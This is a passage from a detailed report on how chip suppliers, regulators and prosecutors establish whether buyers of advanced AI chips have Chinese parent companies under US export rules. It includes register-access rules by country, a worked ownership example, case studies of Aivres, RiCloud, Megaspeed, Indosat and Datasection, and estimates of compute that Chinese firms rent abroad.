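A company's own register of members (its shareholders) is better evidence of shareholdings than Companies House. Mondaq's *Company Law* notes that every British company must keep its own register, and that since January 2026 private companies can no longer keep it at Companies House instead. A supplier can ask the customer for a copy.

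A 2018 EU directive opened beneficial ownership registers to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down unrestricted public access in November 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy. Under the replacement rules, applicants need a "legitimate interest" in combating money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing, which journalists and campaign groups working on those subjects are presumed to have. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer within 12 working days, which they can extend by another 12. Successful applicants can see the owner's name, nationality, country of residence and stake, along with a description of the ownership structure, but they may not see the evidence behind the entry. ALTIUS's *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?* (2026) explains that companies in Belgium must upload supporting documents such as share registers, but that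 outside applicants can't see them.

It is unclear whether a chip supplier has a legitimate interest. The directive, as reposted by Lawplayer, includes people who are likely to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering or related crimes. A server maker checking a Dutch customer is about to do business with it. But if the server maker is concerned only with the American headquarters rule, its purpose is different, and breaking that rule isn't necessarily a crime in the Netherlands. The supplier might do better to ask the customer to provide its own register entry.

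Access also varies a lot between countries. Kyckr's *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU* found that 23 of the 27 member states had made access lawful for people with a legitimate interest, but only 44.4% of the registers, or about 12, were open in practice to journalists, researchers and regulated businesses from outside the EU. Kyckr sells company data, so it has a commercial interest, but its finding fits with other reports. Boffa's *EU Commission may open new cases against states lagging on registry access* reports that the Commission was considering action against governments that had missed the July 2026 deadline. Estonia stopped publishing its data in bulk that month, according to the e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*.

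A later ruling may also restrict public access to ordinary shareholder records. Latvia published details of every shareholder in its public limited companies, and 17 minority shareholders objected. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law doesn't allow unconditional online access to such personal data, even to help enforce sanctions. But EU data protection law mainly protects individuals, so a member state can probably still publish the name of a Shenzhen company that holds shares. Under the headquarters rule, that name is more useful than an individual shareholder's.

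The United States has gone furthest in the other direction. States often don't require companies to list their shareholders in the company register. In 2021 Congress created a federal database of beneficial owners, open to officials and banks but not the public. The Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to it in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Only foreign entities registered to do business in the United States still have to report, as Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

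A Delaware company wholly owned by a company in Shenzhen counts as American under the federal beneficial ownership reporting rules, so it does not have to report its owners. The Treasury is also deleting the ownership information it already holds on US persons. Earlier filings that name foreign owners may survive, but American companies no longer have to update them. A few states and the companies' banks still ask about beneficial owners, according to *FinCEN Permanently Ends BOI Reporting for U.S. Companies* (Jean-Newman, 2026). BIS can also subpoena records from a company in the United States.

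In Singapore, outsiders can see a company's direct shareholders but often not who is behind them. The companies regulator, ACRA, sells business profiles that list shareholders and flag nominees, although Kyckr notes that buyers need a Singaporean digital identity in practice. Infoproff says only public agencies can find out whom a nominee acts for. Since July 2020, companies have also had to file their controllers' details with a central register, but the public can't see those details, according to ACRA's *Filing with the Central Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)*.

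Malaysia's companies commission sells profiles that list directors and shareholders. Since April 2024 companies have also had to report their beneficial owners, generally anyone with at least 20%, but the public can't search this information. Malaysian officials can look up the owners of a company once they have identified it, but the trade minister's remarks in December 2026 suggest that they were still trying to identify the company.

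### Conclusive evidence, red flags and neutral facts

For most purposes, an investigator can treat ultimate ownership as settled if the current audited accounts of a company clearly headquartered in Shenzhen include the chip owner as a subsidiary, and that company has no parent company. A certified share register showing that the Shenzhen company owns all the chip owner's shares is equally good evidence. Either document proves ownership only as of its date.

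The clearest red flags are a refusal to provide a share register, a loan guarantee from a company with no declared stake, and payment from an unrelated Chinese company. A shared address is a red flag only if it is a real office, because thousands of unrelated companies may register at the address of the same law firm or registration agent.

Shared staff are a stronger sign if the same finance director approves payments for both companies than if an engineer left one for the other. Two directors with the same name may be different people. Hundreds of thousands of people in China are called Zhang Wei, and writing names in the Latin alphabet makes different Chinese names look identical. An investigator therefore needs a date of birth, an identity number or at least the Chinese characters.

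Some facts attract attention but don't show who the parent company is. A company whose founder was born in Shanghai but lives in Amsterdam and runs it from there doesn't have a Chinese head office. A Chinese fund with 8% of the shares and no special rights isn't a parent. Treating either fact as proof would deny a legitimate business its chips, and in the founder's case might also be illegal discrimination.

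A Dutch registration, a Dutch director and a Dutch bank account prove little about who ultimately owns a data centre, because a Chinese company's Dutch subsidiary would normally have all three. A billing address is also weak evidence. CBS News reports that when Nvidia began classifying its sales by the customer's headquarters instead of the billing location, it attributed another $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales to companies headquartered in China.

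### A chain with a missing link

Suppose a Dutch company orders 1,000 H100s from a supplier. To find out who owns the buyer, the supplier traces four companies in the Netherlands, the British Virgin Islands (BVI) and China. All four companies are invented for this example.

| Company | Who owns it | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch operating company, which will own the chips | Dutch holding company, 100% | The purchase order, and a Dutch company register extract that names the sole shareholder |
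| Dutch holding company | BVI company, 60%; Shenzhen company, 40% | The holding company's own share register, which it supplies on request |
| BVI company | Unknown | A certificate of incorporation, and a list showing one director, who works for a corporate services firm |
| Shenzhen company | Thousands of shareholders, none with more than 12% | An annual report filed in Hong Kong, which gives a head office in Shenzhen |

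According to the annual report, the Shenzhen company appoints two of the Dutch holding company's five directors and has guaranteed a $25 million loan to buy the chips. It plans to rent 400 of the chips, or about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold in the remote access rule. In its audited accounts, it classifies the holding company as an *associate*, a business that it influences but doesn't control.

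These documents show that the Shenzhen company has a large minority stake and several other ties, but the supplier can't show that the company is the parent. The accounts are evidence that it isn't, although the auditors might not have known about a private agreement with the BVI company. Whoever controls the BVI company appears to control the data centre, and the supplier doesn't know who that is.

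The answer to the licence question depends on the missing owner:

- *An investor in Singapore who runs the BVI company from there.* The BVI company is the ultimate parent and its real head office is in Singapore, so the headquarters rule doesn't apply.
- *The Shenzhen company.* It then holds 60% + 40% = 100% of the Dutch business, and the supplier needs a licence.
- *The Shenzhen company's chairman, who runs the BVI company from his office.* The BVI company arguably has its head office in Shenzhen, so the supplier probably needs a licence.

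The BVI government may already know which of these is true. Mondaq's *Beneficial Ownership Information In The British Virgin Islands, Including Legitimate Interest Access* explains that BVI companies must generally tell the registrar about anyone who owns or controls 10% or more. The register isn't public, but since 1 April 2026 people who can show a valid interest have been able to apply for information from it.

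The Dutch beneficial ownership register might also help. An individual who owned all of the BVI company would indirectly own 60% of the Dutch operating company and should therefore be listed. If the entry listed only the Dutch managers, that would be another red flag for the supplier. It still wouldn't prove that there was a Chinese parent, because five siblings who each owned a fifth of the BVI company would each hold only 12% of the Dutch company and might not be listed.

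The supplier's best option is to ask the customer for a certified copy of the BVI company's share register, a signed statement naming its beneficial owner, and evidence of where that person got the money. An owner with no visible wealth who had just paid for 60% of a data centre might well be a nominee.

### What a seller, an agency and a prosecutor have to prove

The same file could be enough for a supplier to stop a sale and far too thin for a prosecutor to charge anyone.

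A seller can ask questions without first proving anything. BIS's guidance generally lets it rely on what a customer says unless there is a red flag, but it must not avoid learning inconvenient facts. The remote access rule adds a duty to ask about the data centre's own customers. In this example, the hidden 60% stake and the Shenzhen company's loan guarantee are reason enough to hold the shipment. If the customer won't identify the BVI owner, the seller should refuse the order or apply to BIS for a licence. If one of the known shareholders were on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule were in force, Red Flag 29 would be stricter still.

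An agency that wants to add a company to the Entity List needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials decides by majority vote, without a trial, and can rely on classified information. The committee needs facts about conduct, such as evidence that the data centre serves a Chinese weapons laboratory, but it doesn't have to know who owns the BVI company. The Shenzhen shareholder's 40% stake would not justify a listing by itself.

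BIS can also impose a civil penalty on a supplier if it shows that the supplier more likely than not broke the rules. For a sale to the Netherlands under the headquarters rule, this includes showing that the supplier had "knowledge" of the covered parent, in the EAR's broad sense. A supplier that saw the loan guarantee and shipped without asking about it would have a weak defence if the parent turned out to be in Shenzhen.

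To convict a defendant, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they broke the law wilfully, which means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. An individual can face up to 20 years in prison. In a case about this chain, prosecutors would have to prove who really controlled the BVI company and what the defendant knew about it. Obtaining foreign documents through official channels can take months or years, and a 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government permission.

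Prosecutors may therefore learn more from a seized laptop than from any register. For example, it might contain an email in which the Shenzhen company's finance director tells the BVI director how to vote and asks the Dutch managers to keep Shenzhen out of the paperwork. That email would be strong evidence that the Shenzhen company controlled the BVI company, and evidence that the people involved knew they had something to hide.

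## What have investigations of real companies found?

Reporters have done most of the published work on who is behind the buyers of advanced chips, although they have no power to seize computers or subpoena banks. Five cases have enough public evidence to compare. Two concern Californian companies with parents in China, and two concern companies in Indonesia and Japan that reportedly rented chips to Chinese customers. The fifth concerns Megaspeed of Singapore, and it is unclear from the public evidence who ultimately controls that company.

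### Aivres: a subsidiary or a one-third stake?

Aivres, a Californian company, makes servers for AI data centres. It used to be called Inspur Systems, after Inspur Group, one of China's largest computer companies. BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023 because, the US government said, it had sought American technology for military supercomputers. Inspur Systems allegedly changed its name two months later, according to Ex Parte's summary of a patent lawsuit, *Hewlett Packard Enterprises Co v. Inspur Group Co Ltd*.

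Reports on who owns Aivres seem to disagree. CBS News calls Inspur its parent company, and IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* describes Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of a company called IEIT Systems. But according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent. These reports describe different links in one chain:

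- Shandong province owns most of Inspur Group, as The New York Times reports.
- Inspur Group owns 32.12% of IEIT Systems, a large server maker based in Jinan.
- IEIT Systems allegedly owns all of Aivres, through other companies.

The 32.12% figure comes from IEIT's annual report, 浪潮电子信息产业股份有限公司's *2025 年年度报告全文* (2026). A subsidiary of Inspur Group holds another 0.39%. The next-largest shareholder has 2.40%, and the company had about 289,000 shareholders at the end of 2025. When the other shares are this widely spread, a third of the votes is usually enough for control. The report also calls dozens of other Inspur companies IEIT's "sibling companies", which implies that they share a parent.

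The evidence for the bottom link, between IEIT and Aivres, is weaker. In an order in the patent case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Aivres was "allegedly" a wholly owned indirect subsidiary of IEIT, repeating a claim by the plaintiff, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The case ended in April 2025 after the companies reached a deal in principle, according to Law360's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company v. Inspur Group Co., Ltd. et al* (2025), so the court probably never tested the claim. IEIT's annual report doesn't confirm it. The report's table of subsidiaries covers only "some subsidiaries" and doesn't name Aivres, and a separate table of investments puts about 950 million yuan under "other companies".

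Still, Aivres once had Inspur's name, and an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Times that it used the same servers, employees and offices as its parent. Aivres is very likely a full subsidiary of IEIT, which Inspur Group controls through a stake of about a third.

The size of Inspur's stake hardly matters under the headquarters rule, because every company above Aivres is in China, but it would matter a great deal under a 50% test. When Inspur Group was the only company in the chain on the Entity List, its 32% stake in IEIT would have been too small for a rule like the Affiliates Rule to cover IEIT or its subsidiaries. BIS added several Inspur subsidiaries to the list in March 2025, including IEIT under its old name, so a 50% test would now start from IEIT. The Affiliates Rule still wouldn't cover Aivres, because it applies only to foreign companies.

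Whether a supplier needs a licence can depend on the buyer's location. In the patent case, Hewlett Packard Enterprise named a Singaporean company, Kaytus, as another wholly owned subsidiary of IEIT. If that is right, a supplier would need a licence to sell B200s to Kaytus in Singapore but not to Aivres in California.

The Times and ImportGenius, a trade data firm, used shipment records to trace Aivres's later exports. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) and related equipment. Some went to Megaspeed and another cloud company in Malaysia, Aolani, which reportedly serve the Chinese internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance.

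Most of this trade may well have been legal, because Aivres could buy chips in the United States and, before November 2026, normally send them to an unrelated Malaysian company without an export licence. It would have needed a licence if it was buying the chips for Inspur, or if it knew the recipient had a Chinese parent. IBTimes UK notes that the trade records don't establish that anyone illegally transferred restricted chips to China.

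The Times also investigated Maginfra, a company founded in China in 2025 that imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. The Malaysian supplier also did business with Inspur companies. Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper, but its office is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and former Inspur employees filed many of its patents. The legal representative of Maginfra's parent company has also held positions at companies affiliated with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners. These facts suggest a close relationship, but not necessarily common ownership. Because Maginfra is in China, the chip rules apply to it whoever owns it. In 2026 the US government approved it for a licence to receive Nvidia's H200.

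Aivres, Inspur and Maginfra did not respond to the Times. Nvidia said it sells to well-known partners who work with it to comply with export rules. Four officials told the Times that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres, but it wasn't clear how far the inquiry had got. BIS has not put Aivres on the Entity List.

### RiCloud AI: a new company with a parent in Shenzhen

The parent of RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose, is Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, which has its head office in Shenzhen and is listed in Hong Kong. CBS News found this in corporate filings with help from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates companies through public records. RiCloud has a covered parent, but Nvidia counts RiCloud's purchases as American sales in its accounts.

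RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was founded, and is now a "preferred" partner with priority access to advanced chips. The number of chips it has bought isn't public. The best-known figure comes from a planned $120 million deal in 2026 to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a small Taiwanese whisky importer that had decided to move into data centres. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips, or about 130 million TPP.

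CBS News says that RiCloud signed this deal, but UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny* reports that a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission described it as a non-binding letter of intent. Agencia had paid a possibly refundable deposit, and nothing guaranteed that RiCloud would deliver any servers. A count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies have should therefore exclude the 130 million TPP, which was only planned.

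Agencia had a closer connection to RiCloud than an ordinary customer would. CBS News reports that Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, also became chairman of Agencia, which then made data centre commitments of between $488 million and $598 million. (Li had earlier chaired Global Switch, the group that Australia's Defence Department left.) Having the same chairman doesn't make Yuxing Agencia's parent company, but it is a good reason to ask who controls Agencia.

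As an American company, RiCloud could buy the chips in the United States and sell them to an unrelated company in Taiwan, normally without an export licence. A lease is less clear because RiCloud would still own the servers after they reached Taiwan. BIS applies the headquarters rule to purchasers as well as recipients, so RiCloud would probably need a licence to send them there. It would not need a licence if the servers stayed in California and Agencia used them remotely.

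Nvidia did not answer CBS News' questions about how it had checked RiCloud, and Agencia did not respond to a request for comment. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. UKNIP reports that Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester have urged the Commerce Department to tighten the rules on sales to American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### Megaspeed: a parent that explains little

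Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has had at least three owners. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* traces the changes through Singapore's company register:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | The company registers as 7Road International |
| March 2023 | It becomes Megaspeed, and its ownership passes to Huang Le Limited |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata, a new Singaporean company, becomes its sole owner |

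Bloomberg has described the original business as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company. Huang Le is also known as Alice Huang, who was a Megaspeed executive at the time. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

The last change came in the same month as the headquarters rule, which BIS had announced in October 2023. The two may be unrelated, but anyone checking Megaspeed under the new rule would have found a Singaporean company whose parent and director were also Singaporean.

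Those records don't show who made the decisions. Alice Huang stopped being a director of Megaspeed in November 2023, but the company says she officially left on 30 August 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described her as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and a key controller at the time of the suspected offences it was investigating. Police concluded that she had given them inaccurate information that played down her role, and gave her a stern warning. A supplier that relied on the list of directors could have missed her role.

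Megaspeed's head office is also hard to locate. Reporters couldn't get into its registered address, and they found an interior design firm at the address Swiftdata was using in early November 2026. The ministry said that none of the people under investigation had been in Singapore since the inquiry began in February 2025. If those people run Megaspeed, its "nerve center" may not be in Singapore. If they run it from China, which the published evidence doesn't establish, the headquarters rule would cover Megaspeed regardless of who owned Swiftdata.

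By Bloomberg's count, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Alibaba was reportedly a customer, and Malaysian business documents show financial ties between it and a Megaspeed subsidiary.

Whether those purchases were legal depends on facts that investigators haven't published. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent or head office, kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba, most lawyers would have thought the business lawful until November 2026. If it had a covered parent, its suppliers needed licences. Sending restricted chips on to China without a licence would have been illegal whoever owned the company, and US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether that happened.

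Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count all its chips and review its compliance. A full count could help show whether any chips are missing, but wouldn't show who controls the company.

BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing products (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). The listing is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues (The Free Press Journal, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*). Singapore's police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people over possible false declarations about server purchases. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had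 committed that offence, partly because they had received little information from the United States and other countries.

One of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Suppliers already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Apex because its parent is Chinese, so the listing mainly affects sales of ordinary equipment.

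Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the listing lacks a footnote that BIS often uses to extend restrictions to foreign-made products. A BIS spokesperson replied that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS seems to be right about AI chips, because its foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. The missing footnote could still matter for other foreign-made equipment that a data centre needs.

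### Indosat and INF Tech: a customer in Shanghai

In 2025 Aivres sold 32 racks of Nvidia servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Before the purchase, Aivres helped Indosat sign up INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, as a customer. The Wall Street Journal reported the deal that November, relying partly on people who knew about it, according to PC Gamer.

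Indosat, the Indonesian company that owns the servers, has had a joint venture as its majority shareholder since a merger in 2022. Ooredoo, from Qatar, holds 50.1% of the joint venture, and CK Hutchison, from Hong Kong (part of China under the chip rules), holds 49.9%. Ooredoo includes Indosat in its group accounts, so under the accounting definition the ultimate parent is in Qatar and the headquarters rule doesn't apply. But Ooredoo's stake is only 0.2 percentage points larger than CK Hutchison's, and BIS has never said how it treats joint ventures.

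At 72 B200s a rack, the deal covered 2,304 chips, or about 83 million TPP, which is almost seven times the remote access threshold.

The servers probably stayed in Indonesia, and INF Tech probably used them remotely. PC Gamer says that they ended up in China, but this is probably a misreading. The same article reports that export lawyers thought the deal complied with US rules, and they could hardly have said so if Indosat had sent Blackwell chips to Shanghai without a licence.

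The lawyers' view was reasonable under the 2025 rules, but is weaker now that BIS says the headquarters rule has always covered customers that rent more than half of a data centre. BIS's reading is most plausible in arrangements like Indosat's, where the company found the customer before buying the servers. It isn't public whether INF Tech used more than half of the data centre.

INF Tech said it does no research with military uses and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulations. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. No public US action against Indosat or INF Tech has followed. However, if INF Tech still has all 2,304 chips, Indosat must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving it.

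A former Commerce Department official told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customers as well as the exporter. Without it, suppliers had to vet customers themselves, and Aivres had a stake in the result because it had helped bring the customer in.

### Datasection and Tencent: an allied owner

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a similar arrangement in Japan, one of the 18 allied countries. Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that used to analyse marketing data, now rents out AI computing power. According to the newspaper, Tencent had secured access through Datasection to much of the computing power of about 15,000 Blackwell chips, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. Datasection's data centre projects were in two allied countries, Japan (Osaka) and Australia (Sydney).

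Datasection has its head office in Tokyo, and the published reports don't identify a Chinese parent. The contracts went through an intermediary, Datasection hadn't publicly named Tencent, and the newspaper relied on people familiar with the arrangement. Datasection's link to Tencent is therefore less certain than RiCloud's link to Yuxing, which anyone can check in company filings.

If all 15,000 chips were B200s, they would total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the remote access threshold. The B300s planned for Sydney would raise that total. Tencent may use only some of the chips, but even a tenth of them would be 4.5 times the threshold.

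A supplier would have needed a licence to sell these chips to Tencent in Osaka, but not to sell them to Datasection. Most lawyers at the time thought Datasection could rent them to Tencent. Datasection says its business complies with export rules. The newspaper's report didn't accuse either company of breaking the law, and no US enforcement action over the arrangement has become public.

Legal changes since then have affected Datasection more than almost any other company in an allied country. If Tencent is still its main customer, Datasection faces the same February deadline as Indosat. If Tencent used more than half of either data centre, BIS could also argue that Datasection's suppliers should have had licences from the start.

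### What the cases have in common

| Company that bought the chips | Chips or money involved | Covered parent? | Separate Chinese customer? | US action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aivres, California | More than $3 billion of Blackwell computers and equipment exported | Yes, in Jinan | Reportedly, through its buyers | An inquiry, according to officials |
| RiCloud AI, California | 300 servers in a non-binding letter of intent | Yes, in Shenzhen | Not shown | None, and no accusation |
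| Megaspeed, Singapore | At least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Not shown | Yes, according to trade records and press reports | Entity List; criminal investigation |
| Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 chips, for about $100 million | Probably not, but close | Yes, INF Tech | None known |
| Datasection, Japan | About 15,000 chips | None known | Yes, Tencent, according to press reports | None known |

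Agencia, the whisky importer, would be the hardest to classify, because public reports show that it shares a chairman with a Chinese company, but not that it has a Chinese parent or customer.

Adding up the amounts in the table would count some machines twice, because Aivres supplied Indosat and also some of Megaspeed's servers. At the price Indosat paid, about $3.1 million a rack, $3 billion would buy roughly 960 racks, or 69,000 B200s. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Aivres also sold other Blackwell machines and equipment at other prices.

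Both companies with a clear Chinese parent are in the United States, where the headquarters rule doesn't apply to their purchases. Reporters haven't shown in any of the five cases that a Chinese company bought advanced chips through a subsidiary abroad, which is what the rule was written to stop. The rule may have mostly worked, or reporters may have missed such purchases because shipment records are available for Malaysia and Indonesia but not for the EU. The unnamed source who estimated how many chips such subsidiaries had bought didn't identify the subsidiaries.

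In the Indonesian and Japanese cases, even the best check on the owner would have made little difference. A supplier could have traced all of Datasection's shareholders without learning about Tencent. It would have needed the customer contracts to identify Tencent as the user.

Foreign ownership is also a poor guide to which sellers get caught up in smuggling cases. CBS News describes two American prosecutions over servers that allegedly went to China. Both manufacturers would have passed a test based on who owns them. One defendant, who denies the charges, is a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American company. The other, who has pleaded not guilty, was a reseller for the French-owned 2CRSi. Prosecutors have not accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing, and the company says it reported the customer to the authorities itself.

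The last column of the table is weak evidence of what each company did. Before it listed Megaspeed, BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that the government held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it. A company may be absent from the list because it did nothing wrong or because officials decided it was a bad time to act.

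## How much AI compute in allied countries has a parent outside them?

Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI computing power ("compute") in the 18 allied countries belongs to companies with a Chinese parent. The nearest figures cover who operates data centres around the world and how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. They suggest that most foreign-run compute in allied countries has an American parent, and that Chinese companies rent large amounts abroad, mainly in Malaysia.

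### Who operates data centres outside the United States?

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) list 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and took nothing directly from Perplexity's summaries.

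That search was more likely to find projects that governments had announced than private leases that neither side wanted to publicise. Many of the arrangements reporters have since uncovered were private leases.

The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They started with a list of well-known companies, sorted by headquarters location, then checked whether each operated the project or only supplied money or equipment. The 12 Chinese companies on the starting list include Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, but not Tencent or GDS. The researchers may have added those two by hand where a source named them.

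Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used reported investment as a stand-in for compute. The projects they found, some of them only planned, totalled about $360 billion. Investment is a rough measure because it also pays for construction, which costs more in some countries than in others, and because large buyers get discounts.

| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
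|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Chinese companies therefore operated about $3.6 billion of projects outside China, which is less than the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. But projects with no identified operator were worth about $130 billion. If Chinese companies operated a tenth of those by value, their share outside China would rise from 1% to 4.6%. Richardson and colleagues say their figures probably understate what Chinese companies operate. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so the list leaves out two years of rapid construction.

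The American share is more certain. Where the researchers could identify an operator, American companies accounted for about 75% of the investment. The paper also says that foreign companies operated about 53% of the total, but this seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49%, nearly all of it American.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Researchers usually measure a country's compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed as its mix of chips. The most widely quoted estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. In October 2026 it estimated that remote access would supply about 24% of China's AI compute by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam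 sanções para obter chips* (2026). Smuggled chips supply another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

The IFP added up the chips that China makes, imports legally, smuggles in and uses remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the totals:

| | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute available to China | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | 8.8 million |
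| Remote access | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Remote access as a share | 22% | 32% |

The shares in the last row are calculated from the rounded totals, which probably explains why they differ slightly from the IFP's own percentages. A 24% share of 4.6 million H100-equivalents is about 1.1 million, more than 1,400 times BIS's remote access threshold.

Press accounts of the study give no range of uncertainty, but it must be wide, because nobody keeps a public record of smuggled or rented compute. The IFP says rented compute is hard to measure, since cloud companies rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses.

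*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. Epoch based the low end on indictments and press investigations. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. The IFP's share is 22%, but its total includes the 24% that China rents through overseas clouds, which Epoch leaves out. Without that 24%, the IFP's smuggled share becomes 22 ÷ 76, or 29%, which is fairly close to Epoch's.

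The range for how much Chinese companies rent is much wider, from about 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) bases the upper bound on everything available on the rental market. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves 16 million, removing what American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers leaves about 9 million. The lower bound comes from reported rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

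ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, has published two estimates of the share of China's compute that is rented through remote access. In April 2026 it estimated more than a third. In November, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and estimated about a fifth. The amount of rented compute rose only slightly, from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 1.2 million. The share fell because the estimate of China's total grew from about 2.8 million in April, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, to the roughly 6 million that the November figures imply.

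A second ChinaTalk writer had checked the April total by estimating how much compute China's AI industry needed, and also got 2.8 million. The two writers didn't share their numbers beforehand, but ChinaTalk warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

The estimates therefore agree more closely on how much compute Chinese companies rent, about a million H100-equivalents, than on the share of China's compute this represents. The estimates aren't fully independent, because they draw on many of the same press reports and on Epoch's data.

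The IFP made its forecast for 2027 before BIS issued the remote access rule, so it is best read as an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

### One data centre, four different counts

These figures can't simply be added or compared, because the Rotterdam data centre from the first section would count differently in each. It has 1,000 H100s. The chip owner's parent is in Shenzhen, the operator's is in Tokyo, and the customer's is in Beijing.

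| Type of data | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Operators (Richardson and colleagues) | A foreign operator that is neither American nor Chinese |
| Chip owners (Epoch AI) | 1,000 Chinese-owned chips, if someone had traced the Irish company to Shenzhen |
| Remote access (IFP) | Only the chips that the Beijing company's subsidiary rents |
| Trade statistics | 1,000 chips entering the Netherlands |

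Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes data on the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers. The published categories don't separate chips that Chinese companies own abroad from chips in China. Epoch AI notes that the data don't show who uses the chips, and most leading AI developers don't own the ones they use.

The percentages are also shares of different totals. For example, Chinese customers could use half of Malaysia's compute while getting less than a fifth of their total compute from Malaysia.

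Some of the investment that Richardson and colleagues counted was for planned projects and may never have become working computers. They found reports of setbacks, such as delays or cancellations, at 30% of the projects in Malaysia and 25% of those in the Netherlands and France.

### The 18 allies

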